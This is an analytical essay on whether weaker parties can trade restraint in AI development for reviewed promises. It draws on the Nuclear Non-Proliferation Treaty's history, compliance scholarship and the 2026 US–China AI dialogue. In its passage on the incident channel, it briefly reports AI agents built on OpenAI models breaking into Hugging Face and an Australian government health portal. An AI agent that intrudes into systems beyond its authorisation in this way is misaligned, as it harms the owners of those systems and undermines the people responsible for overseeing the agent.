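# Reciprocal commitments to restrain AI development: can weaker parties accept limits in return for reviewed promises?

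## The bargain in the nuclear treaty and its counterpart in AI

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) dates from 1968 and has been in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons accepted a definite, immediate limit: they promised not to acquire them and agreed to let inspectors confirm that they had not. Members that already had the weapons kept them and made an indefinite promise to negotiate towards disarmament "in good faith", with a conference of all members every five years to review progress.

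Many people who think about restraining artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn lessons from the nuclear case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. An exchange like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a reciprocal commitment, meaning a promise of restraint given in return for another party's promise, whether or not it is legally binding. Restraint means not developing an AI capability that one could pursue, or developing it more slowly. The parties might be states or companies. A leading state is one whose developers build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. At present, the leading states are chiefly the United States and China. A non-possessing state has no frontier AI of its own, and a frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models.

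### What each side gave

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides states into two classes by date. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), and a state that exploded its first device later cannot.

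Articles I and II ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to hand weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear state build them. Under Article II, the other states undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Article II is far more demanding, because it requires states to do without the weapon, while Article I requires the five nuclear-weapon states to protect a monopoly that they had every reason to protect anyway.

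Article III provides for verification, which means checking whether another party is keeping a commitment. Each non-nuclear state must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Founding members had to open talks with the agency within 180 days and have an agreement in force within eighteen months of starting them. The nuclear-weapon states have no comparable obligation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the IAEA as able to inspect and report but not punish. The agency's board has 35 member states, 13 of which hold their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. It can refer a violator to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The five nuclear-weapon states are also the Council's permanent members, and each has a veto.

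In return, Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to help one another with equipment, materials and information.

Article VI, the good-faith clause, commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The duty formally applies to all members, though only five have nuclear weapons to give up. The article sets no numerical target or deadline and provides for no inspections, and states still dispute whether the five have honoured the duty.

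Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member of the IAEA's board, so any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can block a tighter Article VI. The treaty required only one review conference, five years after it came into force, for the parties to judge how they had carried out the treaty. Later conferences, at five-year intervals, are held only if a majority asks for them. The article does not empower a conference to order a remedy or to release the weaker side from its promise, and several conferences have ended without an agreed document.

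Article X lets a party leave the treaty on three months' notice if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The article also called for a conference after 25 years to decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods. Non-nuclear states were the majority, so they could have made the treaty's future depend on progress on disarmament. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely.

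Accounts of the treaty differ on what the non-nuclear states received in return for accepting limits. The legal reference entry *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* lists two promises, help with peaceful technology and negotiation towards disarmament. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) mentions only the help when it summarises what these states get. The difference matters for anyone copying the design. If the non-nuclear states accepted limits for the technical help, the disarmament clause was a courtesy and its vagueness did little harm. But if they did so for disarmament, they gave up something definite for a promise they had no means to enforce.

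### Who would trade with whom

The NPT divides states into two groups, but in AI at least four pairs of parties might strike a similar bargain, and the proposals for checking compliance draw on different precedents. For non-possessing states, Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose certifying whole jurisdictions, following the model of the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping. Certified states could refuse to export specialised hardware to uncertified ones. For rival leading states, the closer precedent is the START treaties between Washington and Moscow. Wasil and colleagues recount that under these treaties each side inspected the other and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. The table sets out a possible bargain for each pair.

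| Parties | What the weaker side would give up | What the stronger side would promise | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading states and non-possessing states | Building frontier AI of its own, or hosting others who do so outside the rules | Access to models and chips, rules on how it uses its lead, perhaps limits on its own development | An international agency, or certification of jurisdictions as in Trager and colleagues |
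| Rival leading states | The attempt to catch up, or part of it (the trailing state) | A cap on its next models, or looser export controls (the state ahead) | Each other, through inspections and exchanged data |
| Rival frontier developers | Training or releasing models beyond an agreed limit (the trailing company) | The same limit, or a slower pace (the company ahead) | Outside auditors, including embedded evaluators, who have continuing access while models are in training |
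| Governments and the firms they regulate | Freedom to train or release models without oversight | Equal treatment of competitors, stable rules, limits on the state's own use of AI | A regulator checks the firm; courts and legislatures check the government |

In the NPT, the side with nuclear weapons also had more power over the terms. But when governments bargain with AI firms, the "weaker" party is the firm, which owns the AI capability, because the government has legal authority over it.

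Some states without advanced AI have more bargaining power than others. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the most advanced chips come largely from one Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on machines from one supplier, the Dutch company ASML. A government with control over part of that supply chain has leverage that most non-nuclear states lacked in 1968. The commentary treats this advantage as temporary, since Chinese firms have strong reasons to reproduce the technology.

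### What a leader could promise

A leader in AI has four different things to offer, and proposals often bundle them.

The stronger party could agree to limit its own AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards AI more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. Their agreement would halt dangerous advances in capability until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. This would require more of the stronger parties than the NPT did, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

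Sharing access is the counterpart of Article IV. Emery-Xu and colleagues sketch an arrangement called NPT+, in which a few states keep the technology, agree norms for using it, and compensate the states they exclude. Compensation might include access to the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send requests to a model without holding a copy. A related proposal that Hatz describes, "Chips for Peace", combines regulation at home, broad sharing of benefits, and limits on hardware for states that stay out. However, the provider can switch off API access. Access may also be less valuable than it sounds, because developers release many strong models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones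 by four months on average. A state that can already download these models would gain about four months from guaranteed access, plus some insurance in case the free releases stop.

A leader could also promise not to use its lead against others, for instance by ruling out AI-assisted cyberattacks on the states that accepted limits. The norms of use in NPT+ are commitments of this kind. The NPT itself offers little similar protection. Its preamble recalls the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force, but none of its articles pledges not to use nuclear weapons against states that gave them up. In AI, such a pledge would be hard to check. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that cyber weapons get almost all their value from secrecy, so a state that let inspectors list its cyber arsenal would largely destroy the arsenal's value.

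The most ambitious offer is shared control, in which an international body, rather than the leader alone, decides what to build and who may use it. The precedents are two American proposals of 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan that followed it, which would have given an international organisation a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activity. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues found the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. A body that takes control while one party is far ahead can easily give everyone else the same impression, whatever its charter provides.

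None of these offers is quite disarmament, which has a clear end point. A country has disarmed when it has no warheads, which inspectors can count, and it keeps its power stations. The AI Frontiers commentary gives three reasons why AI does not fit this model. A state either has the bomb or does not, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI has no input that is as easy to withhold. AI is also a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, so there is no separate stock of weapons to destroy.

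A leader that limits itself keeps the models it has already built and stays ahead. Its promise corresponds to the part of Article VI about ending the arms race, not the part about disarmament. A leader that shares access or promises not to use AI for hostile purposes gives up no capability. Shared control comes closest to disarmament, but a state that hands over a model can keep a copy of the file. The AI promise could still be easier to keep in one respect. A nuclear power has to dismantle weapons it already relies on, while an AI leader only has to refrain from a next step, which it can start doing on the day it signs.

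The commentary allows for an exception if a future system gave its maker a lasting first-mover advantage. AI would then be something one either has or lacks, much like the bomb, though the commentary calls that prospect ambiguous and unproven. Hatz's defence of the comparison does not depend on this happening. She considers the nuclear record useful partly because the differences between nuclear weapons and AI show which arrangements will not carry over.

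The missing end point also makes it hard to say who belongs on which side of the bargain. The NPT could sort countries by whether they had set off a nuclear explosion before a fixed date. For AI, the usual substitute is training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single sum or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. A compute threshold is a limit in FLOP above which a rule applies. Thresholds have the advantage of being numerical, while Article VI contains no numbers. But better algorithms get more out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to cover. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, puts such numbers in the treaty text for concreteness and calls them guesses. It notes that the NPT left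 the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA.

### Who leads, and how fast things move

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier at the end of 2026 as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of companies with competitive models, including a food-delivery firm and an offshoot of a hedge fund. An agreement among frontier developers could start with those three companies signing in the United States, but it is much less obvious whose signatures would be enough in China.

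Most estimates put the American lead over China at four to nine months. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute tested only cyber tasks. By November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that the gap could widen to nine months, partly because of export controls.

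Other measures put the lead close to zero. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as calling the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% in October. These figures conflict with Epoch's less than they seem to, because they measure the gap in test scores and Epoch measures it in time. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier on its own index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month lag comes to about eight points, or some 5% on a scale where leading models score above 150. The lag in time is more useful for a bargain about pace, because it is roughly how long a leader could pause before being caught.

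Some of China's speed in AI comes from following the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top US developers have about sixteen times the compute of their Chinese rivals. That alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If that is right, a pause in the United States would slow China too, and the United States would give up less by promising restraint than the headline gap suggests. Evidence about how much distillation helps is scarce, however. The article also adds two months to the present lead, on the ground that American companies hold their best models back for longer before release.

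The pace of progress is easier to agree on. One common measure is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), both put the doubling time for that length at about four months. At that rate, a seven-month lag means the trailing side's models handle tasks less than a third as long as the leader's. In the five years between NPT review conferences, the length would double fifteen times, growing by a factor of more than 30,000. No one knows whether the trend will last that long, but after even five doublings, the parties at their first review would be discussing systems quite unlike the ones they had agreed to limit.

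## The view that a vague promise under regular review can be enough

Defenders of vague promises argue that the weaker side must usually choose between a vague duty and none, because the stronger side has already refused a precise one by the time negotiators draft a vague one. They conclude that the weaker side should accept the vague duty, provided the agreement also gives it regular occasions to ask what the stronger side has done.

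Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers who had served in government, gave the view its best-known defence in *On Compliance* (1993). They argued that governments mostly keep their treaties and that failures seldom come from deliberate cheating. More often, the text was ambiguous, the state lacked the means to carry it out, or the promised change took longer than expected. Sanctions do little about these problems and burden the governments that impose them. Chayes and Chayes put more faith in reports, reviews, requests for clarification, and the discomfort a government feels when it must explain itself to others whose help it will need on something else.

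A good-faith clause fits this account well. Before the NPT, a Mexican diplomat who complained about American warheads was commenting on another country's defence policy. Once the treaty was in force, he was complaining about a promise the United States had made to Mexico, and he could do so at a review conference. He still couldn't force anyone to disarm, but his complaint was harder to dismiss. At the 1995 conference that extended the treaty, the parties set 1996 as the deadline for finishing a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the text that year, though the ban has never entered into force.

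Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), explain why states might prefer vagueness. They compare agreements by how binding and precise they are, and by how far they delegate interpretation and enforcement to a third party. Soft law is weak on at least one of these three. The non-nuclear states' promise not to acquire weapons is therefore hard, while Article VI is binding but soft on the other two. Abbott and Snidal argue that soft terms are quicker to negotiate, intrude less on a government's freedom of action, and help when nobody knows how a problem will develop, because the parties can avoid fixing a rule before they understand what it should cover. The last reason applies especially to AI.

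The treaties on the ozone layer are probably the best example of a vague agreement that led to strict limits. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised "appropriate measures" to protect the layer but set no limit on any chemical. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase those gases out, and they set up a fund to help poorer countries with the cost. China and India, which had stayed outside the protocol, joined after that. But the chemical industry was already developing substitutes, and frontier AI has no obvious safer substitute.

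### How the non-nuclear states got Article VI

In 1965 neither superpower was offering the non-nuclear states a commitment to disarm. The United States put a draft treaty before the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva that August, and the Soviet Union sent its own draft to the UN General Assembly in September. They disagreed mainly about whether NATO's plans for sharing nuclear weapons would count as spreading them.

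In a joint memorandum that September, the committee's eight non-aligned members, among them India, Mexico and Sweden, said that in return, tangible steps to halt the arms race and reduce stocks should accompany or follow a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. In November the General Assembly's Resolution 2028 called for an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.

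Over the next two years the non-nuclear states specified what that balance should include. India wanted the nuclear powers to stop producing weapons and start reducing their stocks. Sweden proposed a package of the non-proliferation treaty, a comprehensive test ban, and an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons. Several governments also asked for a promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons against states that had none. The American and Soviet delegations resisted, arguing that a treaty loaded with disarmament measures would never be finished. When they submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967, disarmament appeared only in the preamble, where it bound no one, and the text provided for a single review conference after five years.

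A few weeks later, Mexico made the decisive proposal, an article under which the nuclear-weapon states would negotiate in good faith, "with all speed and perseverance", on a ban on all tests, an end to the manufacture of weapons, and the elimination of existing stocks. Mexico deliberately asked for negotiations rather than results. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a three-volume history of the treaty (1980), recounts that the Mexican delegate, Alfonso García Robles, thought writing particular disarmament measures into the text would amount to opposing a treaty altogether.

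The superpowers accepted a weaker version in January 1968. They kept "good faith", dropped Mexico's list, and extended the duty from the nuclear-weapon states to every party. Sweden then pressed for improvements, and the revised draft of March 1968 included the words "at an early date", a specific reference to nuclear disarmament, and the option of further review conferences.

On other points the non-nuclear states got substitutes for what they had requested:

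| What non-nuclear states asked for | What they got |
|---|---|
| A test ban and cuts in nuclear stocks as part of the bargain | A duty to negotiate, with no list of measures |
| A pledge not to use nuclear weapons against them | A Security Council resolution, outside the treaty, about helping victims of a nuclear attack |
| Inspection of the nuclear powers' civil plants as well as their own | Voluntary offers by the United States and Britain to open civil plants to the IAEA |
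| A treaty of limited duration, which Italy and West Germany wanted | A term of 25 years, followed by a vote on extension |

The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Governments had several reasons to accept so little in return. Many had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up an option they would probably never have used. Others could have built one but worried more about their neighbours doing the same. American allies already had a nuclear guarantee from Washington and were under considerable American pressure to sign. Governments could also sign and then put off ratification. West Germany and Italy ratified only in May 1975, days before the first review conference, and Japan waited until 1976.

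India and Pakistan both refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India had fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The treaty would let China keep its arsenal, so other countries' restraint would do nothing about the threat India feared most. Pakistan had supported the treaty in the General Assembly but decided against signing when India, its main rival, stayed out.

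### What the weaker party has to believe

A simple calculation shows why governments in different positions could reasonably disagree about the same vague promise. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let *c* be the value of the capability that a state forgoes by signing. In return it gets *r*, its gain from other weaker states' restraint, and *a*, the value of access to technology. It may also get *d*, the value of the stronger side keeping its promise, and *q* is the chance that this happens. Signing makes sense if

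r + a + qd ≥ c.

Suppose that c is 10, a is 2 and d is 8. A state with dangerous neighbours, for whom r is 6, gets 8 from the neighbours' restraint and the access. The promise has to supply only the remaining 2, so a 25% chance that the stronger side keeps it is enough. If r is only 3, the promise has to supply 5, and the chance must be at least 62.5%. The more a state gains from mutual restraint among the weaker parties, therefore, the less it depends on the vague promise. A state with dangerous neighbours might sign even if it expected little from Article VI.

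The term r should include only the restraint that depends on the state's own signature, because if its neighbours would hold back anyway, the state gets that benefit without signing. The value of r also depends on who else joins. If r would be 6 for a state when all its rivals sign, it might be only 3 when half of them do, so the first states to sign need much more faith in the stronger side than the last ones do.

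Regular review can make the bargain easier to accept if the weaker state can leave afterwards. Suppose the first review would expose any broken promise, and a state that then left could recover 8 of the 10 it gave up. The state with r at 3 gets 13 if the stronger side keeps its word (3 + 2 + 8). If the stronger side breaks it, the state can leave with 8, which is better than staying for 5. To accept the bargain, it now needs a probability of only 0.4 that the stronger side will keep its word.

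| Gain from others' restraint (r) | Probability needed if the state cannot leave | Probability needed if it can leave and recover 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The option to leave makes no difference in the bottom two rows, where a state does at least as well by staying even after the stronger side has broken its promise.

In AI, the right to leave could lose its value quickly. A non-nuclear state with a civil nuclear industry keeps its engineers and much of its equipment, and the design of a basic bomb hardly changes. But a country that stayed out of frontier AI for five years would return to a field that had advanced in the meantime. If it could recover only 5 of its 10, the state with r at 3 would get no more from leaving than from staying, and the probability it needed would rise back to 0.625. Reviews of an AI agreement would have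 to come early enough for a disappointed party to catch up.

The value of r also differs among possible AI bargains. Most non-possessing states have little reason to fear each other's frontier models, since hardly any of them is close to building one. They are threatened mainly by the leading states, so they would rely heavily on the promise itself. Trailing frontier developers, by contrast, each worry that the others will cut corners to get ahead. Each would gain a good deal if they all slowed down, so a vague promise from the leading company might well be enough for them.

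### Whether the restraint held

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were then four. Today there are nine: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Of those last four, only North Korea ever joined the treaty. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and then joined the treaty.

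The comparison is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the NPT slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, and he was pressing for a test ban when he said it. Nobody can observe the same decades without the NPT. American alliances, American threats and the cost of a weapons programme also held countries back.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to isolate the treaty's effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They compared countries over time to see whether those that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Because peaceful countries are more likely to ratify in the first place, they used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to accept such commitments, and adjusted the comparison for it. Ratification was still associated with a lower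 likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons, and they describe the association as robust.

An earlier study, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), also found that treaty members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but concluded that the treaty had not deterred proliferation across the international system as a whole. Both findings can be true if the treaty mostly attracted states that were unlikely to build weapons, while the few determined states stayed out or cheated.

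George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had already raised a general version of that worry in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), a direct reply to Chayes and Chayes. They argued that governments comply with most treaties because they sign treaties that require little of them. A high rate of compliance would therefore not show that review and persuasion work. The more important measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deep agreements give their members a reason to cheat, so Downs and his colleagues expected such agreements to need enforcement.

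Fuhrmann and Lupu partly answer this objection. Their method should remove the bias that arises because some governments are keener on treaties than others, but it is less effective when a government first decides against the bomb and then ratifies the NPT to show it. South Africa did this, and so, more or less, did Argentina and Brazil in the 1990s. A country's record on other treaties may not reflect such a decision. The sample is also limited, because few states have ever pursued nuclear weapons and few now remain outside the NPT for comparison.

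Even a perfect estimate would not isolate the effect of the good-faith clause, because the study measures the effect of joining the whole treaty, including inspections. The non-nuclear states may have kept their side of the bargain because of the promise in Article VI, or because they valued their neighbours' restraint and would have signed without any promise. The evidence does count against the prediction that weaker states would leave in large numbers once the stronger side was slow to disarm. The nuclear-weapon states have never given up their arsenals, and North Korea is still the only member to have announced its withdrawal.

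### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have tried something similarly vague for AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that they held an official dialogue in May 2024 and then no other for more than two years. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping still agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

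Xi's visit to Washington in September produced two nearly identical texts, one from each government. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each government said that the two had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", the Chinese government "in November". The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese government kept writing "AI", and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

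Neither government promised to slow AI development or to refrain from building anything. Just before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke instead of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. The statement did mention a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two countries' armed forces.

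*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident, and specialists disagree about what should count as one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American public broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the US or China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, which would fit Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal, which Triolo's description would not cover because the portal was outside the US and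 China.

Triolo also explained that, for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to send the notifications. Until they do, even a well-meaning government could miss an incident or report it too late.

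An imperfect communication channel might still be worth having. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, argued that if American AI agents accidentally got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would persuade Beijing that China was not under attack. As long as someone answers it, a telephone line helps with that even if nobody has defined "incident".

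By November the agenda was a little more definite. In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in preserving human control. He also described a direct channel for reporting serious incidents but did not say whether it was operating (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

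Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On its face, this goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

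The Chinese account is narrower than the American one. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech outlet Centrum.cz, notes that the foreign ministry's report of the meeting used similar language and mentioned no specific limits on military systems. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding, so the only detailed version is what one American official said on television.

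That version leaves open whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or would have to confirm each strike. Centrum.cz raises this question, and the Trump administration has not answered it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained which actions are "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance.

Downs and his colleagues would probably call this a shallow agreement. Few generals want a machine to start a major operation without them, so both armed forces may have promised what they meant to do anyway. A more precise promise could constrain them somewhat. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations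 unless clear rules set out which decisions humans must make. A rule that slowed those decisions would deprive an army of an advantage it wants. But it would limit how the two countries use AI, whereas a bargain over frontier models would limit what they develop.

The talks have done half of what Chayes and Chayes's argument requires, because they produced some agreement between governments that would never have signed a precise limit. The Straits Times quotes Chan calling an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, suggested the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Within six months the two governments went from agreeing to talk, to naming a dialogue and setting a date for its next session, to discussing military decisions, which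 is roughly the kind of growth the view predicts.

The other half, a claim that one side can press against the other, is mostly missing. In September the governments set a date for their next exchange but, beyond the channel itself, promised nothing that anyone could review there. They may have made a substantive promise in Shenzhen, but they published no agreed text. The non-nuclear states had both halves by 1968, and Mexico had worked hard to move disarmament from the preamble into an article so that someone could later hold the nuclear powers to it.

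The two sides have also traded little. China has accepted no limit on its models, and the United States has offered no access in return. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said the military understanding was unrelated to the competition between the two countries. If he is right, the understanding is more likely to survive the next quarrel over chips, but neither side has anything to withhold if the other ignores it.

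As of the end of November, the next chance to put any of this in writing was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time in 2026. They already had tariffs and the trade truce to discuss there.

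## The view that weaker parties should not trade restraint for a promise

Critics of the nuclear bargain accept that Article VI gave non-nuclear states grounds for complaint, but they object to what those states gave up in return. In their view, a state that gives up its option to build nuclear weapons in exchange for a promise has kept its side of the bargain first, and will have trouble getting the other side to do the same.

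Proponents of this view argue that the stronger side bargains because the weaker side could do something it wants to prevent. In the mid-1960s India, Sweden, West Germany and a few others could plausibly have built a bomb, and both superpowers wanted to stop them. That possibility gave these countries leverage. Once a country signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors arrived, its engineers moved to other work, and it became less likely each year to build a bomb. The nuclear powers then had less and less reason to do anything in return.

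In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the American economist Raymond Vernon described a similar pattern in mining, which he called the obsolescing bargain. Governments offer a foreign company generous terms to open a mine, then raise their demands once the company has invested in a mine it can't move.

Suppose, for illustration, that the stronger side values the weaker side's restraint at 6 and what it would give up by keeping its own promise at 5. Before signing, it would rather keep the promise than go without the restraint. After signing, it already has the restraint, so it gains from keeping the promise only if breaking it is likely enough to drive the weaker side out. If *p* is the chance of that, 6*p* must exceed 5, so *p* must be above 83%. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 56 years, so a nuclear power would be right to put *p* much lower. Defenders of vague promises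 count the members' loyalty in the treaty's favour, but critics think it allowed the nuclear powers to put off disarming.

The calculation leaves out other reasons a government might have for keeping its word, such as protecting its reputation or wanting to end an expensive arms race. Critics can accept that these reasons matter and still object, because the weaker side controls none of them.

They also object to giving the parties a permanent ranking. A lead in technology usually shrinks as others catch up, but an agreement that freezes everyone in place makes the lead a legal status. China counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT because it tested its first bomb a little over two years before the treaty's cut-off date, while India, which exploded its first device in 1974, can never qualify, regardless of the size of its arsenal.

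### What happened to the arsenals

The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*). The Soviet Union accounted for the increase, since the American stockpile had peaked in 1967. Still, the total nearly doubled in sixteen years under a treaty whose members had promised to negotiate an end to the arms race "at an early date".

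By January 2026 the total had fallen to 12,187 warheads, according to SIPRI's summary of its annual survey, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). That is 83% below the peak and about a third of the 1970 figure. All but about 510 belong to the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

The decline in the number of nuclear warheads may be nearly over. The total still falls only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), 2025 was the ninth consecutive year of increase.

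Analysts disagree about what drove the cuts. Liang and Kimball, in *New START on the Brink* (2026), and the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026), credit a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow. Kristensen and colleagues object that officials give recent agreements too much credit, because the overwhelming majority of the reduction came in the 1990s. These accounts are partly compatible, since the first big treaty dates from 1991. But the treaties capped deployed weapons and did not require either side to destroy warheads. Many thousands of short-range weapons left service after Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced withdrawals in the autumn of 1991, without a treaty or inspectors. The end of the Cold War probably explains both the treaties and the announcements.

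Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) traces the sequence of treaties, and the table lists them with the limits in each.

| Treaty | Signed | Limit on each side's deployed strategic warheads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 | In force until 2009 |
| START II | 1993 | 3,000–3,500 | Never took effect; Russia withdrew in 2002 |
| SORT | 2002 | 1,700–2,200 | In force from 2003 to 2011 |
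| New START | 2010 | 1,550 | Expired in February 2026 |

In each of these treaties, two rivals with comparable arsenals each accepted limits in return for limits on the other. The preambles of START I and New START mention Article VI, so the promise to the non-nuclear states wasn't forgotten. But as the critics' argument predicts, it is hard to find a cut that either superpower made because those states had kept their side of the bargain.

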